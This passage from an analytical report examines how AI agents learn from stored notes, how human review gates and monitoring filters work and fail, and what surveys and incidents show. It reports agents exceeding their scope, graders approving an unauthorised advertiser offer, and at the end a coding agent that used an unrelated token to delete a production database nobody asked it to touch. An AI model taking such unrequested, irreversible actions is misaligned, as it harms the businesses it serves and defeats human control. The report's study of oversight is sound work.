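Both agents did worse overall on the second day. Fu and colleagues found that an agent's lesson was often irrelevant because the agent failed at a different step from the one it had written about. On easy tasks, the agent had made few mistakes and so had few lessons, which could mislead it. Both models are now old, and some of the differences may be due to chance because the details of the tasks changed overnight.

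There is also a simple reason why lessons are riskier on easy tasks. A lesson can rescue only a task that the agent would have failed, and it can spoil only a task that the agent would have passed. Suppose the agent succeeds with probability p without the lesson, and that the lesson fixes a share a of the failures and spoils a share b of the successes. The success rate then changes by

(1 − p)a − pb.

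With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, the lesson adds 14 percentage points when p is 0.2 but subtracts 4 when p is 0.8. A note that helps a weak agent may therefore harm a competent one, so a firm should retest its old notes when it upgrades the model.

On a set of hard tasks, hints that people gave GPT-4o while it worked raised its average score from 0.24 to 0.83, whereas learning from its own experience added about 0.04. The people who wrote the hints knew what the task required, so 0.83 is close to the best score such help could achieve. A busy manager would give fewer hints, and some would be wrong.

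### Notes that contain the answer

Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, had much better results with stored corrections. They used the simulated bank from τ-Knowledge, where every agent could search the bank's policy documents. Each agent worked through the full set of 97 tasks four times. One kept no notes. Another was told after each task only whether it had succeeded, and wrote a lesson from that. A third was also given the correct sequence of actions after a failure, and turned it into a short rule for similar situations.

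Mistral Large succeeded in 6.4% of attempts without notes, 10.3% when it learned only whether it had succeeded, and 17.0% with corrections. Corrections raised Claude Sonnet 5's success rate from 24.8% to 39.7%. These averages include the first attempt, when the store of notes was nearly empty. With corrections, Sonnet 5 succeeded 26 times on the first attempt and 48 times on the fourth.

The strict reliability measure, pass^4, does not show this improvement because it counts a task as solved only if the agent succeeds in all four runs. An agent that fails once, receives a correction and then succeeds three times in a row scores the same on that task as one that fails every time. All three versions of Mistral Large had a pass^4 of 3.1%. A firm can better judge whether an agent is learning by its success rate on each successive attempt.

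The corrections probably worked better than those of Fu and colleagues because they contained the full answer and the agent was given the same task again. The simulated customer used different wording each time, but the correct actions did not change. The experiment does not show that the notes would help with a kind of task the agent had never seen. The feedback was also always correct and complete, unlike most managers' comments. The three researchers work at The Memory Company, which makes the memory system they tested, though they have released their data and test software.

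The agents did not always retain what they learned. When Mistral Large with corrections passed a task, it failed the same task on the next attempt 35% of the time. It also failed all four attempts at 3 of the 13 tasks it had passed at least once without notes. The loss of those three tasks is small enough to be chance, but Tablan and colleagues acknowledge that a rule general enough to be useful can be misapplied to a situation that only looks similar.

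Larger collections of notes have further problems. Tablan and colleagues cite work by Zahn and Chana, in which a system that repeatedly condensed its memory lost 60% of its facts and silently dropped limits on its behaviour. They also cite a study of ageing agents that attributes their decline to interference between similar entries and to notes that are not updated when a fact they depend on changes. If a firm lowers its refund limit from $500 to $300, an agent may still approve a $400 refund because a lesson from last spring records one that size as acceptable.

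One safeguard is to test a lesson before storing it. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) uses the results of running a program to help decide whether to accept a proposed change to the agent's written skills. This works for code, but no program can test a lesson about which client prefers a phone call.

### Whether written notes are enough

Some people think the main limit on agents at work is that they do not learn on the job. A new employee also starts without local knowledge, but she makes most mistakes only once, asks fewer questions each week and picks up tacit knowledge by watching her colleagues. An agent whose model never changes starts each day as it did the first. A better model improves the starting point but not the rate of learning, so on this view the employee's lead should grow every month, and a one-day test would miss the difference.

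The best direct comparison of people and AI comes from Earthborne Rangers, a long and complex board game. Blockworks' newsletter *Friday Charts* quotes Epoch AI's finding that people began with low scores, but the best of them mastered the game after five play-throughs, which no AI that Epoch had evaluated ever did. The comparison is with the best players rather than typical ones, and the newsletter's author thought that OpenAI's Astra had not yet tried the game. A game also gives every player the same rules and a clear score, which few offices do.

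Tablan and colleagues argue that an unchanging model can still learn from ordinary feedback if it keeps good notes, and their results show large gains without any change to the model. Notes have advantages over an employee's memory, because a colleague can read and correct them and every agent in the firm can use them at once. They can also stay useful after a firm replaces the model that wrote them. Mistral Large's success rate rose from 6.4% to 28.9% when it used Claude Sonnet 5's accumulated notes, and Sonnet 5's rose from 24.8% to 31.4% when it used Mistral Large's notes.

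The alternative is to change the model itself. In *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026), an agent that fails a task extracts a lesson and uses it to train a small add-on to its model. Over three encounters with a task, this nearly doubled the agent's rate of recovery from failure, compared with trying again. This comparison does not show whether training works better than a written note. Training also requires a model that the firm can modify, and a manager can't read the add-on to check for outdated rules, such as last year's refund limit.

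There is good evidence that notes help where a situation recurs and someone can state the rule, but weaker evidence that they solve the whole problem. On its fourth attempt at the bank, Sonnet 5 still failed 49 of the 97 tasks, although it had received the correct actions after every earlier failure. The coding agents in TellOnce ignored nearly half of the preferences they had been shown. In both cases the knowledge had been written down, so the remaining difficulty was recognising when it applied and acting on it. Other knowledge, such as an account manager's sense that a client is about to leave, might never be written down.

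But the claim that learning is the main limit is also too strong, because better general capability has brought large gains without any learning on the job. The best single-run success rate on CoworkerBench more than tripled between April and November 2026, although no agent could learn from one day to the next. Most of the failed freelance projects came with all the necessary information and gave the agent nothing to learn about a client. Neither side has evidence from an agent that spent several months in one job.

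Firms already collect the data for such learning. McKinsey's *One year of agentic AI* describes a dispute-resolution company that logged and categorised every edit users made to its agents' documents. Its engineers used the edits to adjust the agents' instructions and add to their store of knowledge. McKinsey, which advises firms on such projects, does not report a measured effect of these changes. When accuracy fell suddenly on a new set of cases, a log of each step showed that some users had been submitting poorer data. The obvious lesson, that the agent should read more carefully, would have been wrong. The company fixed the problem mainly by improving the data it collected.

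The quality of the notes also depends on how the work is judged. At the simulated bank, a computer compared the final records with the right answer, so the agent never stored a failure as a success. If a firm used a critic instead, its agent could store the wrong lesson. All five graders approved the unauthorised offer to the advertiser, so an agent that learned from their verdicts would record the offer as good practice and repeat it the next time a programme was displaced.

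## Studies of human review

A model that checks an agent's work can rely on the same assumption that led to the agent's mistake, as all five graders did when they approved the unauthorised offer to the television station's advertiser. The station's sales manager would have known that the agent had no authority to make it, and firms use human review to bring in this kind of knowledge. The value of human review depends on when people look at the work, what they can see and how carefully they check.

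### Where review can happen

A review gate is a point at which a person must approve an agent's action or output before it takes effect. For example, if an agent handles refunds for a shop, a clerk might have to approve each refund before it is paid. The clerk can stop any error they notice, but customers have to wait, and the clerk's workload grows with the agent's.

If the clerk reviews refunds after the agent has paid them, nobody has to wait, and the clerk can see what happened next, such as a complaint. This works only for mistakes the shop can undo or afford. Checking a random sample takes even less work. The shop can use the sample to estimate how often the agent makes mistakes and whether that rate is changing, but most individual errors will remain.

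The agent can also decide when to ask. This uses the least of the clerk's time, but it depends on the agent recognising which requests are unusual.

Human review does not have to interrupt an agent's work. *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* (Weale, Yang and Biernat, 2026) describes an agent that spent 11 hours unattended looking for ways to speed up one of Google's programs. Engineers reviewed its proposals before any reached users, releasing two optimisations and rejecting four. This is easy with software because changes can wait in a separate copy of the code. If an agent spends the night emailing suppliers, the emails go out before anyone reviews them.

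### What a reviewer needs to know

A reviewer needs the original request, the exact effect of the action, the evidence for it and the rule that applies to judge a proposed action. An agent's summary may omit some of the information the reviewer needs. TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI*, an opinion piece by Markus Nispel of the networking company Extreme Networks, gives an invented example. An agent repairs a network at 4 a.m., and in the morning a person reads the log and assumes all is well. The log does not show three other changes the agent made, which were broader than intended.

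Even a complete record isn't enough for a reviewer who lacks local knowledge. If the television station had sent the agent's email to a colleague in scheduling for approval, that colleague might have thought the offer was normal. The sales manager knew the contract and had the authority to agree. A firm should therefore send each kind of request to the person whose knowledge or permission it requires. A single approval queue is simpler to run, but it sends many requests to people who cannot judge them.

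Reviewers also need enough time to check the work and a reason to do so. People often show automation bias, a tendency to accept an automated system's proposals without enough checking. They can also develop approval fatigue, becoming less careful after answering too many requests. Both make review less worthwhile by reducing the share of errors it catches.

### Calling an agent an employee

Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, tested whether the description of an agent changes how carefully managers check its work. They gave 813 managers in human resources and finance 20 minutes to review as many as they could of five documents with planted errors. The documents were job descriptions or budgets, depending on the manager's field. Depending on the group, the researchers attributed the same documents to an AI tool the managers had used, an AI employee they supervised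 called ALEX-3, or a human employee they supervised called Alex.

Across all the managers, the label had no statistically significant effect on any main outcome. It did have an effect among managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on their organisation or workflow charts. In an initial survey, 23% of the 1,261 managers reported that their organisations did this. The table applies the estimated effects to the average for the AI tool group.

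| Managers whose organisations list AI agents | Told "AI tool" | Told "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the review (F1 score) | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Asked for additional review when needless requests carried a penalty | 50% | 72% |
| Responsibility they assigned to themselves | 51% | 42% |
| Responsibility they assigned to the AI system | 19% | 27% |

Human Resources Director's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* (2026) reports the first result as a 16% reduction in error detection. Strictly, the 16% is the fall in the F1 score, which combines the share of errors that a manager caught (recall, R) with the share of the manager's flags that were correct (precision, P):

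F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

A manager could score 0.44 by catching 28% of the errors with no false alarms, or by catching 44% and being right in 44% of their flags. Wiles and colleagues found that recall and precision both fell significantly, so the managers caught fewer errors, but the 16% figure does not measure how many fewer. The scores were low under every label, so even managers who thought they were checking a tool's output missed many errors or raised many false alarms.

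Wiles told *Human Resources Director* that people who find a mistake in a spreadsheet blame themselves, but if they called the spreadsheet Steve, they might start to blame Steve. On this account, managers who asked for another review were passing the job on. Their requests can also be read more favourably. The experiment paid managers for requesting help when they had caught less than half of the errors, so those who had checked badly were often right to ask. In a real firm, the result would depend on whether the next reviewer checked properly or also assumed that someone else had.

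When additional review was free, 98% of the comparison group asked for it. A firm that makes escalation free may therefore learn very little from requests for review about which documents need a second look.

The effect comes from a small group. If 23% of the 813 managers worked in organisations that listed agents, only about 60 of them saw each label. The descriptions also differed in more than the label. Managers had "recently started using" the AI tool, while ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months, and it is reasonable to check a new tool more closely. But familiarity alone doesn't explain the result, because Alex had also been there for six months and managers in these organisations reviewed Alex's documents better than ALEX-3's.

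Wiles recommends that a named person own each agent and answer for its mistakes. This is a reasonable response to the shift in responsibility, but the experiment did not test whether naming an owner would restore the lost accuracy.

### Why a sensible reviewer may stop checking

People can review work poorly without being biased or tired. *Delegation and Verification under AI* models a worker who weighs the effort of checking against the personal benefit, while the employer cares about the result. In this model, arbitrarily small differences in checking skill can lead to sharply different behaviour, and some workers rationally check too little.

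Take the earlier example of an agent that is right 95% of the time and a reviewer who catches 60% of its errors. A check costs 20 and prevents an average loss of 30, so the firm wants every item checked. But suppose that an error costing the firm 1,000 costs the reviewer only the equivalent of 600 in blame and lost bonus, while the reviewer bears the full 20 in time and effort. The check is then worth

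0.05 × 0.6 × 600 = 18

to the reviewer, who skips it. A colleague who catches 70% of errors gains 21 and checks everything. Training the weaker reviewer a little, making the check quicker or giving the reviewer clearer responsibility could each reverse the decision. Reminders to stay vigilant would change none of these numbers.

Tiredness may further weaken human review. In *Your workforce may be biologically unsuited to AI oversight* (Davison, 2026), Anna Collard of KnowBe4 Africa argues that repeated approvals cause a "vigilance decrement", in which attention is heavily strained and eventually shuts down. She proposes that people set limits on what agents can do and step in only when monitoring detects a problem. KnowBe4 promotes AI security agents for this kind of work, so it benefits from the argument, and the article does not measure how quickly reviewers of AI agents tire.

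An approval rate alone can't show whether a reviewer is paying attention, though a high one is often taken as evidence of fatigue. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* gives a rate of 93% for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. At that rate, a user who receives 1,000 requests refuses 70. If a careful person would refuse 50 of the 1,000, an attentive user might catch all 50 along with 20 harmless ones, while a user refusing at random would catch about three or four. To tell the two apart, a firm could plant requests that it knows to be wrong, as Wiles and colleagues did with their documents, and count how many the reviewer stops.

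### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code in their own work. By default, the program asks users to approve each action, but they can let it proceed without asking. New users allowed this for the whole session in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work it does between a user's messages), compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions.

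These figures fit a change in how people supervise. New users approve each step, while many experienced users let the agent work and stop it when something looks wrong. Part of the increase in interruptions is expected, because someone who has turned off approvals has few other ways to prevent a mistake. Anthropic also notes that some users may have changed the settings out of preference. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification about twice as often as people interrupted it, so the agent initiated much of the supervision.

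Neither rate shows how many errors people caught. Experienced users may interrupt more because they notice more problems, or because they attempt harder tasks. People who reach 750 sessions also chose to keep using the product, and others may have left because it made too many mistakes in their kind of work. As Anthropic acknowledges, Claude Code lets researchers follow a whole piece of work, but it is only one product.

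Anthropic concludes that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that Anthropic supports this with an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. An agent that fails half the time might be worth trying on such tasks, but its work would still need checking. The estimate also measures general capability, so a user who has seen the agent misread a particular project may still have good reason to keep requiring approval for its actions.

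### Review at a company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output with AI within a year. Output was measured as the number of merged pull requests per engineer, meaning proposed code changes that became part of the program. The study uses records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

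The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then, it had labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the number of pull requests per reviewer had roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

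The share of pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment also fell, from about 39% to about 21%. The typical reviewer commented in about three reviews a month throughout, but gave roughly twice as many approvals without comment as before.

Because the total number of pull requests grew so much, the percentages alone don't show how the amount of review changed. The table scales them to an initial 100 pull requests. The results are approximate because the published percentages may not all start from the same month.

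| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

People were reviewing more than twice as many changes as before and commenting on about two-thirds more, but the number of changes that nobody looked at had grown about ninefold.

Code quality did not obviously decline. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Much of the earlier human review may have caught little, or the automated reviewers may have caught the errors that people no longer looked for. Some defects may also take longer to appear, or never lead anyone to reverse a change. He and colleagues see their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality,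 but they can't rule out a slower decline.

The reviewers do not seem to have been especially lenient with AI-written changes. He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that AI-written ones were about as likely as others to get a human review and took about 20% longer from first human review to merging. The company's problem was the volume of work. Its developers had unlimited access to commercial AI tools, so reviewers at firms that adopt AI more slowly may be under less strain.

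*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, a 2026 study, found a similar pattern in the public code of 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the rate for those with such signs was lower by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally, so it came mainly from a few people who submit a great deal. The review rate for people who operate fleets of agents fell below 30%, but it had been only about 50% in early 2024, before the researchers could detect any AI use, so some of these people already worked with little review.

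*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests made by a person together with an AI were closed without an explicit review. Contributors who did not own the code they were changing had such work approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. This is worrying if owners know things about a project that these contributors do not. But these contributors may have made simpler changes, which would need less review.

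### Work that still needs a person

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concluded that AI was automating some parts of AI research and development but that "humans remain involved". *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reported that AI wrote most of the production code at Google DeepMind, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute to the work.

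The 88% measures help during the work, not approval at the end, so a change in the other 12% may still have gone through a review gate. The figure also doesn't show what people contributed. An engineer might supply local knowledge, such as an undocumented dependency, or make up for the agent's lack of capability by fixing a faulty calculation. Google would need to record the reason for each intervention to know whether better documents or a better model would reduce the number.

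The amount of help also varies by task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how the company's researchers use coding agents. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running finished models). A single level of autonomy for all of the company's research would therefore be too strict for some tasks and too loose for others.

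### Staged release in Utah

A firm can start with strict review and relax it as evidence accumulates. Utah is doing this with an AI from the company Nolla Health that issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. As Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (October 2026), the AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, and the pilot has three stages:

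1. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect.
2. A physician reviews the AI's decisions afterwards, up to the 500th patient.
3. From then on, a physician checks a weekly sample.

Suppose the physicians find no errors among the first 100 patients. The AI's true error rate could still be well above zero. If it makes an error with probability p for each patient, the chance of no errors in n patients is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

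(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The bound is 2.95% for 100 patients and 0.60% for 500, or roughly 3 divided by the number of patients. A bound of about 3% means that 100 cases without an error can't confidently rule out an error rate that high, not that the AI is likely to have one. An AI with a true error rate of 1% would get through 100 patients without an error about 37% of the time.

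The calculation assumes that the physician recognises every error. If the physician catches only some, a clean record is weaker evidence:

| Patients with no error found | Upper bound if the physician catches every error | Upper bound if the physician catches 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.9% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.0% |

Automation bias is a particular concern here because a physician who sees the AI's choice first may find it reasonable. For some patients, the physician could choose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice, which would give a more independent comparison.

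The bounds also assume that errors are independent, that the AI does not change, and that later patients resemble the early ones. Pooling all 500 patients further assumes that the AI behaved the same way in the first two stages. A new version of the model, or an advertising campaign that brought in much younger patients, would make the earlier record less relevant.

A low overall error rate can hide a serious problem in a small group. For example, some acne treatments are unsuitable during pregnancy. If one patient in fifty is pregnant, the first 100 patients would include about two pregnant patients. Even if both decisions were correct, the error rate for pregnant patients could be as high as 78%. After 500 patients, with all ten such decisions correct, it could still be as high as 26%. It would be safer to keep requiring a physician's approval for these cases until there are enough of them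 to judge, regardless of the total number of patients.

Weekly samples are better at detecting large changes in the error rate than small ones. In a hypothetical example, an AI treats 200 patients a week and a physician checks 20 at random. If a software update raises the error rate to 5%, the AI makes about ten errors a week, and each sample has a 64% chance of including at least one. If the rate is 1%, the chance is only 18%, and finding the first error would take more than five weeks on average. Some patients outside the sample would still have received the wrong prescriptions. Weekly sampling may be tolerable for a short list of creams, but it would be a poor design for a drug that can do lasting harm in a few days.

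The same method would work in an office. A manager could approve an agent's first 100 refunds, review the next 400 after they are issued and then check samples, while still approving rare types and large sums in advance. After the first stage, a possible error rate of 3% might be acceptable for $10 refunds, but not for payroll.

### Many approvals or a few

Critics of review gates argue that reviewers begin to approve requests without reading them, because they learn that most are harmless and seldom need to be refused. In their view, the firm then pays for the gate but gains little protection. It may even become less safe, because everyone else assumes that a person has checked.

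The evidence supports part of this argument. At the company that He and colleagues studied, comments became rarer as the load grew, and the number of approvals without comment doubled per reviewer. But a reviewer can read carefully and still approve without comment, and the available measures of quality did not get worse. Google's engineers rejected four of the six optimisations that their agent proposed overnight, so review can remain effective when there are few decisions and the reviewers understand the program. The studies give clearer evidence that reviewers comment less under heavy load than of how many errors get through as a result.

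The usual reply is to keep fewer gates and put them where the risk is highest. Suppose a reviewer has an hour a day for an agent that makes 200 requests, four of them harmful. Reading everything leaves 18 seconds for each request. If a filter selects 20 requests, the reviewer has three minutes for each. Assume that the reviewer catches 30% of harmful requests in 18 seconds and 80% in three minutes. Reading everything catches an average of 1.2 harmful requests. If the filter selects a share f of the harmful ones, the reviewer catches

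4 × f × 0.8 = 3.2f.

The filter is better when f is above 37.5%. If it selects 90% of the harmful requests, the reviewer catches 2.9 of the four. If it selects 25%, the reviewer catches only 0.8, having spent the extra time on the wrong requests.

Cursor's *Auto-review* describes such a filter for the company's coding agent. Restricted working environments and fixed lists of permitted commands cover many actions, and a model judges those that depend on context. The model blocks about 4% of the actions it checks and explains the problem to the agent, which can often find a safer way to proceed. Only about 7% of chats in this mode interrupt the user at least once. These vendor figures show that a filter can greatly reduce the number of approvals, but they do not measure f, the share of harmful actions that the filter selects.

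A model used as a filter may miss the same errors as a model used as a critic, such as the unapproved offer to the advertiser. Simple rules avoid this problem when software can recognise the action. A payment system can send every refund above $500 to a supervisor without judging whether it looks suspicious. The station could hold every message that offers an advertiser a new slot, but only if someone who knows the contract thinks to write that rule.

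Other decisions are hard to reduce to a rule. In *When the machine should stop and call a human* (Bolling, 2026), the head of an investor relations company gives the example of deciding which customer needs a phone call instead of another automated email. The email itself may not look risky. For such work, a firm could combine fixed gates with random samples, which sometimes reveal errors that nobody had thought to look for.

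The argument for using only a few gates is therefore sound if the filter is good, but there is better evidence that this saves reviewers' attention than that it catches harm. None of these studies ran a fair test, which would give the same reviewers an hour with every request and then an hour with a filtered selection, using the same planted errors both times.

### The legal duty of oversight

The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many of those that assess job applicants or creditworthiness. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

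The Act also requires that overseers be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system. Article 26 requires an organisation that uses such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

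This does not generally mean that a person must approve every action. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces, two competent people must, with some exceptions, separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For most other high-risk uses, a firm could have people approve some decisions and monitor the rest, provided that they can intervene effectively. *Anthropic Measures AI Agent Autonomy in Real-World Use* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's study, reports that the study similarly recommends that policymakers focus on making intervention possible and avoid rigid controls.

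These duties do not apply yet. An amendment postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The earlier date is for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and the later one is for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. An agent that only reschedules supplier meetings would normally fall outside both groups. Where the duty applies, Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate or limit on a reviewer's workload, so a firm will have to show by other means that someone with 18 seconds for each decision can oversee the system effectively.

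## Surveys and incident reports

Companies that use agents have to decide how long an agent may work before somebody checks the result. Surveys and interviews show what limits they have chosen and what they think goes wrong. Incident reports show how a limit failed, or that nobody had set one.

### How long agents run before a person steps in

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of people who build agents and interviews with 20 teams, conducted between April and November 2025. It analyses the 86 of 306 valid survey responses that concerned agents in regular use or on trial. Sixty people answered a question about how many steps the agent takes before a person has to intervene. Of these, 68% said ten at most and 47% said fewer than five, whereas research prototypes ran for much longer.

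The interviewed teams had set such limits deliberately. In 16 of the 20 cases, the agent followed a sequence of tasks that people had fixed in advance. For example, an agent that helps clinicians get insurers' approval for treatment always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews the medical need, then identifies risks. It decides how to do each step, but not the order of the steps.

Teams also restricted what their agents could change. One agent investigates software faults but can only read the live system, so it writes a report and leaves the repair to an engineer. Another has the same permissions as the employee using it. About half of the agents in the survey (52%) serve the firm's own staff. Teams said they start with internal users because mistakes do less harm and experts are close at hand.

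The number of steps is a rough measure of autonomy, since one step may be a search and the next a payment. The sample was also small and not random, as many respondents came through a conference, an online course and the researchers' professional networks. Even a random sample of 60 would leave a margin of error of about 12 percentage points on the 68%. Pan and colleagues advise against treating their figures as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Agents may also run for longer now, as Google's coding agent did overnight in 2026.

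Asked about their main challenge, 38% of the builders chose core technical performance, which includes reliability, while 17% chose compliance and 3% chose governance. The interviews suggest that part of the reliability problem depends on each team's circumstances. Seven teams lacked tests that covered their own cases and relied on expert review while they wrote such tests. One team had no use for a standard test because every client had its own tools. Another found that a newer model could break an agent's existing workflow, so it kept older models running alongside the new ones.

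### What executives blame

Executives give a different answer in *The Enterprise AI Playbook* (Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson, 2026), a study of 51 AI projects at 41 organisations based on company documents and interviews of about an hour. Asked what had been hardest to fix, interviewees named managing change, improving data or redesigning a process in 77% of cases. They consistently described the technology as the easiest part. The researchers conclude that the difference between good and bad outcomes "was never the AI model".

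In 61% of the projects, the company had already failed at least once. Pereira and colleagues found that first attempts tended to fail when a company applied AI to a broken process, left the project to technical staff, or expected the model to solve problems that required reorganising the work. A translation company's first recruiting system failed because it did not account for bias and because managers assumed that AI would repair a poor process. For the second attempt, the chief executive took charge, and the team mapped the whole process before building a working system in about a month.

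Local knowledge mattered in some of these projects. A logistics company that receives over 100,000 repair invoices a year found that most of its 750 invoice templates were repetitive, which nobody had checked before. Its experienced staff then reviewed thousands of the AI's outputs and explained every mistake. A semiconductor company's early agents worked in demonstrations but not in daily use. The facts needed to diagnose a customer's fault were spread over five or six document collections belonging to different teams.

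The study cannot support the claim that the model never makes the difference, because it covers only projects that succeeded. If a company gave up because its model was too weak, its project is not among the 51. A second attempt also comes later than the first, so it may have had a better model as well as a better process. In the study itself, the choice of model made no difference in 42% of the projects but mattered at least somewhat in the rest. One marketing executive kept people on the last 20% of the work because AI could not yet do it well enough.

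Builders and executives may be describing different parts of the same problem, since builders spend their days on wrong outputs while executives hear about departments that won't use the system. The two studies also asked different questions, and only about a fifth of the Stanford projects used agents.

Pereira and colleagues also compared forms of oversight. The median productivity gain was 71% where the AI handled at least 80% of the work alone and people reviewed exceptions or a small sample, and 30% where a person approved every output. They acknowledge that this partly reflects the choice of tasks, since companies use the lighter form for frequent work with recoverable errors. Gains also depended heavily on the task. Clinical documentation usually had an approval step and averaged a 66% gain, while insurance claims usually had none and averaged 50%. A hospital therefore could not expect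 to gain the difference between the two medians by dropping physician approval. The productivity figures also do not measure how many errors got through.

### Surveys by companies with something to sell

Software companies also sponsor surveys about agents, including several in 2026 on whether firms had already had trouble with them. PR Newswire (2026) published the results of an Economist Enterprise study supported by the data security company Rubrik. Mascellino's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (2026) reports on a survey by the research firm EMA. DIGIT's *Half of Firms Report AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026) covers research by Gravitee, which sells tools for managing agents. The News International's *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent went rogue* (2026) describes a Harris Poll survey of 685 chief information officers in eight countries for Dataiku, which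 sells software for building and controlling AI.

| Survey | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rubrik, June | A "disruptive" incident related to an agent | 98% |
| EMA, September | An agent acting beyond its intended scope | 65% |
| Gravitee, November | A security incident involving an agent | About 50% |
| Dataiku, September | An agent breaking company policy, with effects on the business or its customers | 31% |

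These results came out within five months of each other, so a change in the agents is unlikely to explain a range from 31% to 98%. The surveys differ in both samples and wording. A "disruptive" incident could be an agent that stopped working for an hour, whereas Dataiku's question covered only incidents that broke a policy and affected the business. Headlines about agents "going rogue" change the meaning further, since few people would use that phrase for an agent that broke a policy by doing exactly what an employee told it to do.

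The British figure in Dataiku's survey was 53%, and The News International infers that British organisations have a particular problem with governance. The British sample was probably small, since IT Brief UK reports that an earlier Dataiku survey of 600 chief information officers included only 75 from the UK, all from large organisations. With 75 respondents, the margin of error on 53% would be about 11 points, so chance alone would not explain the gap.

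Heavier use of agents might explain it, however. Suppose that 31% of firms with a certain number of agents have had an incident, and that incidents occur independently. Among firms with twice as many agents of the same quality, the share would be

1 − (1 − 0.31)² ≈ 52%.

British firms could therefore report far more trouble even if their agents were no less reliable and their governance no weaker. To test this, the survey would need data on how many tasks the agents had done.

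Vendors' explanations of these problems also tend to match their products. Denodo, a data management company, surveyed 850 executives and found that 67% of organisations struggle with data security and access controls for AI (Martin, 2026, *Most organisations face data trust barrier to AI, Denodo study finds*). *The trust problem with agentic AI is really a data problem* (Hale, 2026) covers a report associated with Boomi, which sells software for connecting companies' data. In TechRadar's *Why single-player AI is holding back the agentic enterprise*, the product chief of Asana, which sells software for organising work, blames a lack of guardrails, shared structures and organisational context.

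The Asana article concludes that capability is not the problem because only 6% of companies fully trust agents to run core processes alone. The figure does not support this conclusion, since trust would be just as low if agents had all the context they needed but reasoned badly or ignored the rules they had read. Missing context is still a plausible cause, despite Asana's commercial interest in that explanation. The agents in *WorkWorlds* found less of the evidence when they had to search all of an employee's files.

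A manager can report that an agent issued a wrong refund but usually cannot see why. The manager can only give a belief about the cause, and only one that the questionnaire's options allow. Surveying more managers would not solve this problem. Without a controlled test, the best evidence of the cause is a detailed record of what the agent did.

### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, whose software car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. The database held the live data those firms depended on. The founder, Jer Crane, published a detailed account the next day, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

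The Cursor agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it came across a login credential that did not match. It tried to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data, although nobody had asked it to delete anything. It needed an access token, which works like a password for software, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created that token for adding and removing web domains, but Railway's system also accepted it for deleting storage volumes. The system deleted the volume in nine seconds without asking for confirmation.

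The volume held production data. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only the staging environment. It also had not read Railway's documentation on how volumes work across environments. Deleting a volume also deletes its backups, as that documentation warns, so the most recent copy Crane could still reach was three months old.

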